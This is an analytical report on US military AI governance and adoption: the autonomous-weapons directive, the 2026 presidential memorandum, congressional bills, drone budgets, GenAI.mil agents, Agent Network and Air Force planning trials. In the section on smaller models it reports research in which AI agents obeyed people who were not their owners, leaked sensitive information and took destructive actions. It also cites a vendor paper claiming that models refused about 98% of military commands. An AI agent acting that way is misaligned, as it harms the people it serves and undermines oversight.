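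Jamming makes the rule harder to apply. A drone that has lost its link can't receive human input, so its only lawful option under the directive is to stop. The Department of Defense's 2012 version explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft from choosing new targets when communications fail. The 2023 version drops that sentence. A drone built to select its own targets after losing contact would now count as having an autonomous mode, which would normally require senior officials' approval. The practical change may be small, because officials could also have approved such a drone as an autonomous weapon under the 2012 version.

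### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US officer, must agree both times. The under secretary for research must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding. The weapon must go through the process again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Formal development begins only after preliminary design work, and "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so engineers can build and try out a prototype before anyone senior reviews it.

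Several kinds of weapon skip the review, and some AI systems fall outside the directive altogether.

| Use of AI | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Missile homes in on a target that an operator chose | Semi-autonomous; no senior review |
| Ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Autonomous; no senior review |
| Crewless boat shoots down attacking drones while a remote operator supervises | Autonomous; no senior review |
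| Loitering munition searches a wide area for enemy radars | Autonomous; review before development and before fielding |
| Swarm chooses and attacks enemy soldiers by itself | Autonomous; review before development and before fielding |
| Agent breaks into an enemy computer network | Not covered |
| Agent drafts a list of targets for an officer | Not covered |

Weapons that skip the review still have to meet the rules on judgment, testing, time and area.

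The exemptions are better evidence of what the department wants than its general principles. They mostly cover cases where an attack arrives too fast for people to respond, the machine fires at objects and never at people, and an operator can step in. In 2012 the exemption for these cases covered the defence of crewed bases and platforms. In 2023 the department extended it to the protection of uncrewed craft and to networked defences located away from the base or ship they protect. As drones grew more important, officials made it easier to field narrow machines for narrow defensive jobs. This is fairly strong evidence of demand for bounded autonomy, because somebody had to argue for each change.

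The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The 2012 version of the directive excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 version doesn't, but a separate clause still requires the armed services to have lawyers review each weapon. The waiver doesn't cover the requirements for human judgment and testing or the limits on time and area.

Congress has since required the Pentagon to report waivers. The AGORA database of AI laws lists this rule, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as enacted. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the Pentagon must notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of granting a waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. An earlier act requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons the department approves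 and deploys. Basumallik and colleagues point out that nothing obliges the Pentagon to tell Congress promptly when a waiver runs past its expected end.

### The directive is not a ban

The Pentagon sometimes describes its own rule on autonomous weapons wrongly. In a June 2026 statement for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article on the Washington news site NOTUS, a department official claimed that, under Directive 3000.09, forces using autonomous weapons have always kept a human operator "in the loop". That phrase usually means that a person approves each engagement. The directive doesn't require this, and it even defines weapons that engage targets without further intervention and sets out how to approve them.

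The directive doesn't ban any kind of autonomous weapon. Three senior officials could in principle approve a swarm that selects soldiers as targets on its own, if they were satisfied about judgment, testing and law. Just Security argues that, on a natural reading of the directive, the US military doesn't currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapons, and says it knows of no reports that the military has deployed one. That may be true, but a reader can't confirm it from the directive, which specifies who must approve such a weapon but doesn't record whether they ever have.

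US forces have kept the option of using machines that choose targets, provided they complete some paperwork and get three signatures at each of two stages. Anyone who believes they have already renounced such machines will underestimate what they would give up in a treaty on autonomous weapons.

### What it leaves out

Besides cyber capabilities, the directive excludes unarmed craft, mines and anything that isn't a weapon, which takes in nearly everything a headquarters might use.

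Suppose an agent reads a night's worth of satellite images and proposes 200 buildings as targets. An officer reviews the list in half an hour, or nine seconds per building, and approves it. Crews then fire missiles at the coordinates. Under the directive's definitions, the officer selected the targets, so the missiles aren't autonomous weapons and the agent isn't a weapon. The directive therefore doesn't require anyone to test the agent against enemy deception, such as fake vehicles painted on a roof, or require an under secretary to approve it.

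If the agent sent the coordinates straight to the launchers, without the officer spending nine seconds on each building, the agent and launchers together would probably count as an autonomous weapon system, and the full set of rules would apply. Just Security predicts that cases like this will make the definitions harder to apply, because future autonomy may lie more in a network of connected systems than in any one weapon.

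Some broader principles do apply to planning software. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for all its AI, and it reprinted them in the 2023 directive. One requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses. Another requires the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The principle of defined uses fits a program that finds ships in satellite images. It fits a general-purpose agent badly, because much of the agent's value lies in uses that nobody defined, such as the sudden search for a Polish airfield that Herrman describes. An official could write down "staff work" as the defined use, but testing whether a system is safe for staff work wouldn't mean much. Taken literally, the principle favours Drexler's services over general agents. But officials adopted it in 2020, when they had no general agents to buy,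 so it is weak evidence that they would turn one down today.

### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 5 June 2026) is much more direct about general models. It replaces President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI and directs agencies to make "the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The memorandum also gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their procurement so that staff get models as good as those the public can use, from several suppliers.

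This is an official request for broad competence, more for people at desks than for weapons. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, describes "surging demand" that faster adoption would meet. But an order to speed up adoption is ambiguous evidence of that demand. Officers may have been pressing for these models while procurement rules stood in the way, or senior leaders may have been consistently enthusiastic while the lower ranks were indifferent.

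The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each term. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions. A robust system maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some it was not designed for. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

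None of these definitions limits the range of tasks a system may take on or how long it may pursue an objective. Steerability describes an agent with a standing objective at least as well as it describes an AI service. Corrective action can come after the system has acted. An agent that reorganised a division's supplies for a month, while officers watched a dashboard and occasionally overrode it, could satisfy all four definitions. So the control the White House asks for is the ability to notice and fix problems, and a system under that control could still have broad authority as well as broad competence.

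Another passage of the order, which may matter more for an international agreement, requires agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The order followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the use of the company's model. A government that refuses to let its own suppliers restrict a military model would presumably object even more to a foreign inspector who could do so.

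### The rewrite of the directive

The president's 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 fell on 3 September 2026, and the Pentagon must review the directive every year after that. As of early December, no revised text appears to be public. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without publishing it. Members of Congress may know more, because the defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

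The instructions for rewriting the directive are very general. The White House wants adoption that is "deliberate" and respects the chain of command, and a directive that keeps up with what AI can do. These instructions could lead to stricter testing for language models in weapons, or to a shorter senior review process.

A week after the order, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new version of the directive sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less able to use their judgment (Gallego, 2026). Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official assigned to update the directive in 2022, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys.

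Horowitz's reason is a claim about what armed forces want. It is plausible for weapons, because when a missile battery fails, the people nearest to it are usually its own crew and their comrades. The claim seems weaker for planning software, whose mistakes show up days later in another unit, where they are easy to blame on bad luck.

### Congress

Congress has so far mostly demanded information. Its defence act for fiscal 2026 told the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The committee covers advanced AI up to and including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. By 31 January 2027 the committee must give Congress a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing such systems. It must also forecast how the technology, including AI agents,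 will develop, assess how advanced AI would affect operations and what adversaries are doing, and propose guardrails that keep people appropriately involved in decisions.

The report could be the clearest official account yet of how far the US military wants to go with general agents. Basumallik and colleagues give reasons not to expect too much. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and need only meet every three months, so it may meet three or four times before the report is due. The law required the committee to be set up by 1 April 2026, but by 30 June there was no public sign that it had been.

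The same act gave another Pentagon team until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing AI models, and the department until January 2028 to apply it to major systems. Developers will have released many new models by then. A "major" system has at least 500 users a year, so an agent used by only 50 planners wouldn't count, even if they used it for the most sensitive operations. The team must also set the level of assessment by how risky a model's end use is, which is hard to do for a general-purpose agent because its users keep finding new uses for it.

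The bill for fiscal 2027 goes further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June, which would write the directive's review process into law and partly define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would have to keep records of how it selected its targets. It isn't clear how operators could take manual control of a drone that has lost its communications link, so the manual-control requirement might restrict autonomy more than the directive does.

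Two of the Senate provisions go beyond weapons. One would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would not cover nuclear targeting. The other, according to NOTUS, would forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. That would extend the standard to headquarters for the first time, and an officer who had half an hour to review 200 buildings might have to justify that pace. But the bill doesn't define human judgment in planning, so a review of nine seconds per building might still meet the standard.

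The Senate committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and, Liang writes, largely supported more use of generative AI and agents. The rules came mostly from a bill by senior Democrats, and the Republican majority accepted them. Evidently many legislators in both parties see no conflict between wanting capable agents everywhere and keeping a person responsible for force. The committee would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check these systems, but the administration's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds.

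The House Armed Services Committee's version, approved on 5 June, is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying which commanders or operators are responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. Both texts are committee drafts from the summer of 2026, and the final law may differ a good deal from either.

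### Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence's main rulebook on AI, JSP 936, was issued in 2024 and covers all AI in defence, including planning tools and office software. Project teams must assess the ethical risks of what they are building, and the more serious the risk, the more senior the person who must accept it. A general-purpose agent in a British headquarters would therefore have to go through this process, which Directive 3000.09 doesn't require for its American counterpart. For weapons, Britain asks for "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American standard.

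JSP 936 sets out a procedure for accepting risk and does not limit how capable a system may be. A British official who wanted a very capable planning agent would need to document its risks and get someone senior enough to accept them.

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, covering lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. Several closely follow the Pentagon's 2020 principles, including those on well-defined uses and the ability to switch a system off. Each ally decides how to apply the NATO principles. Because thirty governments had to agree on the wording, the principles are weak evidence of what any one ally's military wants.

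### Whether programmes follow the rules

If an organisation's projects neglect a rule, the rule is weak evidence of what the organisation wants. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the Pentagon's record in October 2026. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, covers "Responsible AI", the department's programme for putting its 2020 principles into practice. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for the programme, and a 2022 plan divided them into 64 lines of effort. By February 2026 the department had reported 378 uses of AI, and those GAO examined included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

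GAO also surveyed ten officials who work on ten weapons and other AI projects, and NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results. Four said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. Six said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, which is arguably a good sign because it suggests that they had looked for them. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.

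Ten projects out of 378 are too few for a precise estimate. Even if GAO had picked them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The officials were also describing their own work, so their answers may be too favorable.

Departing from the tenets is more serious for a weapon project than for planning software. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are a memo and not a formal instruction, so a planning agent that didn't follow them would only depart from good practice. But Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the 2022 plan, which is organised around the same tenets, so a weapon project that disregarded them could breach a binding directive. NPR doesn't identify which four projects departed from the tenets.

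The office that helps project teams with all this had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, or one person for every 126 uses of AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. GAO thought the Pentagon unlikely to fill the vacancies. It recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and define responsibilities more clearly. The Pentagon agreed, but by 22 October it had done neither, NPR reports. Hegseth had said in a January speech that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

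The staffing suggests that the department's leaders put fast adoption ahead of assurance. It is much weaker evidence about the priorities of the people who build and use the systems. Officials told GAO they could better follow the guidelines if they had more access to people who understood them.

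## What the Pentagon is funding and fielding

The rules allow the US military to use both narrow machines and general agents, so its programmes and budgets are better evidence of what it wants. In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars for drones and gave most of its staff access to commercial language models.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a six-page memorandum from Hegseth dated 9 January. The department aims to build an "AI-first" force through seven projects, each with a single leader and six months to give a first demonstration. The memorandum describes most of the projects in one sentence each, so sorting them takes some guesswork.

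| Project | Purpose | Kind of AI it seems to call for |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology firms try out new ways of fighting with and against AI | Mostly bounded autonomy, to judge by the name |
| Agent Network | Agents for battle management and decision support | General-purpose agents |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulation with AI | AI services |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | AI services, probably built on general models |
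| Project Grant | Deterrence through "dynamic pressure" | Unclear |
| GenAI.mil | Leading commercial models for three million personnel | General models that answer requests |
| Enterprise Agents | A playbook for building and deploying agents in office work | General-purpose agents |

Three of the seven projects are about agents or general models, and only Swarm Forge seems to be mainly about machines that fight. But the armed services already had large drone programmes, which Hegseth told them to speed up separately, so this split doesn't mean the Pentagon cares more about agents than about drones.

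For an international agreement, the strategy's purchasing rules may matter more than its projects. Hegseth wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. An agreement that froze AI capability would cut off the supply of better models that this rule is meant to speed up. In September the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That statement leaves room for a limit that also binds China, but it is not a request for one.

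The strategy also bases future funding for AI systems mainly on how much they are used and how they affect missions. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. This gives offices a reason to use AI even when it doesn't help them, so high usage is somewhat weaker evidence of demand.

### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon's current drone programme grew out of Replicator, a 2023 plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones to counter China. By 2025 Replicator had stalled, and it had critics in Congress and no permanent office or steady funding (Defense One, 2026). Late that year the Pentagon folded it into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). In July 2026 Hegseth ordered the appointment of a single manager for all uncrewed systems (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026).

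On 30 September Hegseth went further and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer and with some of the powers of a separate armed service. He argued in the speech that Ukraine had succeeded because it could adapt, not because of any one type of drone (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is supposed to handle both procurement and combat, so that engineers can change a drone within weeks of hearing what went wrong at the front.

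The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. A 30 November memo requires the Pentagon to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and calls for the command to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command needs legislation, but under the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

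In the same memo, the command's approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange". The cost exchange compares the price of an attack with the value of what it destroys or the amount it forces the defender to spend. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who directs DAWG, worries about a $100,000 drone attacking a $2 billion ship.

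This mission is about numbers, price and speed of adaptation. It doesn't specify how much the machines should decide for themselves, and a remotely piloted drone could serve it as well as one that finds its own targets. Marks also told a conference about a special forces exercise in Alabama that used six to eight kinds of drone, each requiring different skills, and called for one or two standard systems. People evidently still do much of the operating. DAWG's own systems may be more autonomous, but Marks said they are all secret.

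### The 2027 request for drones

For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for DAWG. The group had received $225.9 million the year before. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) puts the increase at 24,070%.

Part of that increase reflects a change in accounting. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the request covers all uncrewed efforts, including training and sustainment, and brings them under common oversight for the first time. It is fairer to compare requests for the whole department in both years. In fiscal 2026 officials sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, a total of $16.5 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). For 2027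 they sought more than $70 billion, roughly four times as much. Even this comparison may overstate the growth, because the 2027 total seems to include some munitions and supply work that the earlier figures may have left out.

Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down the $53.6 billion.

| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 | 32% |
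| Defences against drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy (machines that work together) | 4.5 | 8% |
| Institutions and personnel | 4.3 | 8% |

Only 8% of the request is explicitly for autonomy. The true share is probably higher, since some drones come with their own guidance software, but most of the request is for hardware, defence and supply.

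The cheapest drones are also poorly suited to running a general-purpose agent. Oliverio reports that the US Army plans to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or about $2,900 each. A drone at that price can't carry the computing power that a leading language model needs. It could get instructions from a model elsewhere while its communications link worked, but anything it does on its own will almost certainly be narrow.

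Congress is unlikely to approve most of this money in the form the Pentagon wanted. All but $1 billion of DAWG's request depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by simple majority. None of the congressional spending bills had included the reconciliation money by August, according to Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026), and the House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for DAWG. After the Democratic wave in the November midterms, McDougall judged in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (2026) that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option.

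Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) also reports that senators moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation requests into the ordinary budget, with drones among their priorities. Drone programmes may therefore get well above the $1 billion, though much less than the Pentagon requested.

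The request is weaker evidence of what the Pentagon wants because it was made through reconciliation. Officials said they put high priorities there because the money is more flexible and suits technology that changes quickly. But they also risked not getting the money. If the Pentagon had considered $50 billion worth of drones indispensable, it could have asked for them in the ordinary budget and cut something else.

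In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if reconciliation failed, the department would have to ask how many "exquisite weapons and systems" it was willing to sacrifice for low-cost autonomous ones (Freedberg, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, 2026). Willingness to give up expensive weapons for cheap drones is stronger evidence of priorities than a request for extra money.

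### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's website for commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon has since added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The military version of ChatGPT supports unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to the U.S. Air Force's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Hegseth wants models available at every level of classification.

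Use of the site has grown very fast. DefenseScoop (2026) reported figures from Michael showing that the department had 80,000 AI users in December and that GenAI.mil had 1.5 million by June. Graham reports that more than two million people used it in one week in September, about two-thirds of the three million who could. Hegseth had told every member of the department to log in, so the early figures partly reflect compliance with his order. The order is a less convincing explanation for two million users in a single week nine months later, and many of them presumably find the models useful.

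Users can also build agents with a tool called Agent Designer. They describe what they want in plain English, and the software builds an agent that can carry out several steps, draw on various kinds of data and serve a whole team. The Department of War offers the tool to all three million personnel, according to its *Launch of Agent Designer*.

Pentagon workers built over 103,000 AI agents in less than five weeks, an official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Some of the most popular agents draft reports on lessons learned or "staff estimates", which set out what an operation would require. By November the total had passed half a million, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Google-sponsored page.

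The agents do less work than these totals suggest. In April people used them about 180,000 times a week, fewer than two uses per agent. Since a popular agent could account for thousands of those uses, a large share of the 103,000 must have gone unused.

Many of the agents are also far simpler than the word "agent" suggests. Highland, in *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*, describes them as "narrow, task-specific assistants." One answers questions about uniforms from a single dress regulation, which makes it an AI service rather than a general-purpose agent. When a supervisor asks whether a certain jacket is allowed, it finds and cites the rule.

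Drexler's picture therefore fits much of what people in the Pentagon have built so far, except that these assistants are narrow uses of a few very general models. A limit on those models' capability would affect all half a million assistants at once, though an assistant that only looks up jacket rules has little need for a better model next year.

The Pentagon is also replacing some specialised software with these broader platforms. On 26 June it moved the policy-search functions of GAMECHANGER, an older AI search engine, into GenAI.mil, according to the Department of War (2026). Maven, the Palantir system that US forces use to find targets, has replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems, as Croxton reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). One would expect these changes if making separate tools work together is a real burden for headquarters. However, a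 combined platform is not necessarily a general agent, because Maven could do ten separate jobs without choosing which one to do next.

### Enterprise Agents and Agent Network

The January strategy describes Enterprise Agents in one sentence, as a "playbook" for developing and deploying agents that will "transform enterprise workflows". "Enterprise" means the business side of the department, such as pay, contracts and personnel. It is unclear how much authority these agents will get. An agent that only checks invoices needs almost none, but one that also pays them could do a lot of damage before anybody noticed an error.

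Agent Network is closer to combat. Under the strategy, agents would help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the Pentagon's digital and AI office leads the project with the regional commands that run US operations in the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The contractors are Palantir and Lumbra, whose software coordinates groups of agents.

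Agent Network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems for critical developments and turn any they find into options for a commander "within seconds". If they noticed missile launchers leaving a base, for example, they might propose tracking the launchers, striking them or moving friendly ships out of range. The Pentagon says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

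That statement closely follows the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, and if it is accurate, Agent Network falls outside the directive on weapon autonomy. The promise is also narrower than it may sound, because the agents do much of the work of sorting through thousands of possible developments and deciding which few reach the commander. A commander can reject every option presented but can't easily consider a target that the agents never raised.

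Some critics doubt that agents can do this work reliably. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, the former software executive Vishal Sikka argues that language models can do only a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text they produce, so they must fail at sufficiently complex tasks. This objection to agents seems weak because they can write out more steps or hand a calculation to ordinary software.

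In the same article, an official who works on intelligence security said that many Pentagon offices are deploying agents and that it is very hard to track how each agent performs. Defense One reports that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

### Smaller models for military work

Some military buyers want alternatives to the biggest commercial models. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* describes WarClaw, an agent from the American company EdgeRunner AI. EdgeRunner trains smaller models on military material it has selected, with help from former soldiers. The models can run on a unit's own computers without an internet connection, which matters on a submarine or anywhere an enemy is jamming communications. The company says WarClaw can't choose its own strategy for a task without the operator's permission.

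EdgeRunner has contracts or research agreements with Special Operations Command and the army's special forces school. It is also working with the navy to put its software on submarines and warships. These arrangements show interest more than large demand. In a cooperative research agreement, for instance, the government contributes staff or facilities but doesn't pay the company.

Its founder, Tyler Saltsman, argues that agents from the big AI companies are dangerous for the military. Researchers from Harvard, MIT and elsewhere found that agents built on two well-known models obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions. That is a reason for caution about agents in general, and a smaller model isn't necessarily safer. A paper Saltsman co-wrote found that well-known models refused about 98% of military commands. But he sells the alternative,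 and a large developer could presumably train a version of its model that refuses less.

WarClaw specialises in one subject but handles many kinds of task. It searches databases, interprets intelligence reports, looks things up on the web and drafts briefings, which covers much of what a junior staff officer does. WarClaw is better evidence that units want models they can control and run offline than that they want narrow ones. But if small models prove good enough for most staff work, a military could lose much less by accepting a limit on frontier models.

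### Where the systems fall

On the grid of competence and authority, nearly everything the Pentagon has described in public has narrow authority.

| | Narrow authority | Broad authority |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow competence | Cheap attack drones; single-document assistants on GenAI.mil | None publicly known |
| Broad competence | GenAI.mil's chatbots; WarClaw; Agent Network | None publicly known (Enterprise Agents might get there) |

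The single-document assistants count as narrow because of the job their users gave them, although their underlying models are broad. Agent Network is the hardest system to classify. It can't strike anything, but its agents run continuously, so it is the closest system in the table to an agent with a standing objective. Moving it into the right-hand column would require new permissions but probably not a new model.

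### Freedom from vendors' limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that officials want to decide for themselves what those permissions are. Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly the department's most widely used frontier model at the time. The Pentagon asked AI companies to allow "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance, and it refused to allow fully autonomous weapons because it considered frontier models too unreliable for them. In February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth then moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon had put any frontier model in an autonomous weapon, and the dispute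 doesn't show that it wanted to put Claude in one. But the Pentagon chose to lose a model it relied on rather than let a supplier rule out that use, although having other suppliers made the choice easier.

The January strategy had already called for "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) interprets this to mean that military AI would have to meet the same legal standard as any other use of force, and no stricter one. The Pentagon's directive on weapon autonomy still applies, but the Pentagon can rewrite it on its own, while changing a limit in a contract would require renegotiating with the supplier.

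### Comparing the sums

Judging by its budget, the Pentagon seems to want drones far more than general models. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, or up to $800 million in all. For 2027 it requested $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems, about 21 times as much.

These figures aren't directly comparable, however. The $16.9 billion is a one-year request, most of which Congress may not grant, and the $800 million is a contract ceiling that the Pentagon need not reach. Comparing that ceiling with the $225.9 million DAWG received in 2026 instead puts general models ahead by more than three to one. That comparison is no better, because it omits the drones that the armed services were buying from their own budgets.

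Even perfectly comparable spending figures would mislead, because hardware costs more than software licences. The army's $1 billion buys 340,000 drones. A one-way attack drone can be used only once, and replacing it costs about as much as the original. If the four AI companies received their full $800 million, that would be about $270 for each of the department's three million personnel, and adding a user costs little more than the computing time. A headquarters could come to depend on general models for most of its work and still spend less on them than on spare parts.

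The Pentagon also announces programmes well before putting them to use. Replicator had a famous launch and lasted about two years, and its latest successor has no commander. Even money that Congress has approved can take a long time to reach a programme. Almost a year after the previous reconciliation law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of the funds, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

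By this measure, the headquarters systems are further along than their budgets suggest. GenAI.mil has two million weekly users, and more than 100,000 people use Maven, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Agent Network has no comparable public figures, and the Pentagon's announcement of it is mostly in the future tense.

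## Trials of AI in military planning

The Pentagon hasn't published any results for Agent Network, but American forces have run several trials in which AI did staff work alongside officers or in competition with them. The US Air Force conducted the largest public series of these trials. In one of its experiments, 97% of the best software's plans were workable, compared with 48% of the plans people made.

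### The Air Force's DASH experiments

DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, tests software for battle managers, the crews who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* explains that the Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions and works on one in each sprint. Programmers spend two weeks building microservices, small programs that each do one job and pass on the result. They sit beside the crews and rewrite their code as the crews try it out.

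American and Canadian crews took part in the first DASH sprint in 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the Air Force's claim that AI made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes.

In the second sprint, in July 2025, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers worked on choosing the best available weapon for a target. This is hard because a battle manager may need two weapons on separate aircraft, an intelligence aircraft to support them and a data link. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem.

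Officials gave very different figures for the gain in speed. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that crews produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. By those figures, the software was 120 times faster and produced 400 times as many plans per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said the gain was sixteen-fold. Perhaps one of them measured only the time the software took to produce its list and the other included the time the crew took to choose from it, but neither explained the difference.

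Claude also warned that some of the machine-made plans wouldn't work. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, so a busy crew could easily miss them. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* is more favorable, reporting that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true, because the crews made mistakes too. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and a single correction to its code would have raised that above 90%. At 70%, a list of 300 options would contain 90 bad ones. Because the software ranked its options, how often the top few are sound matters most, but the Air Force hasn't published that figure.

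In the third sprint, in September 2025, American, British and Canadian crews and seven programming teams had to produce whole courses of action for problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account, that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met that standard.

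Several features of this trial favoured the software. The results compare the best of several tools with people in general, and the Air Force hasn't published the other tools' scores. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training and put them under time pressure. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) mentions a participant with two years' training who had no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same instructions and weapons data, about 20 pages in all, which the people often forgot or misremembered. The company with the best tool had converted the whole briefing into a form that its software could process, so the 97% partly reflects its staff's work. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

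The simulation also couldn't fully model the weather, so organisers announced its effects manually, such as the closure of an airfield. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that the programmers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described after the second sprint.

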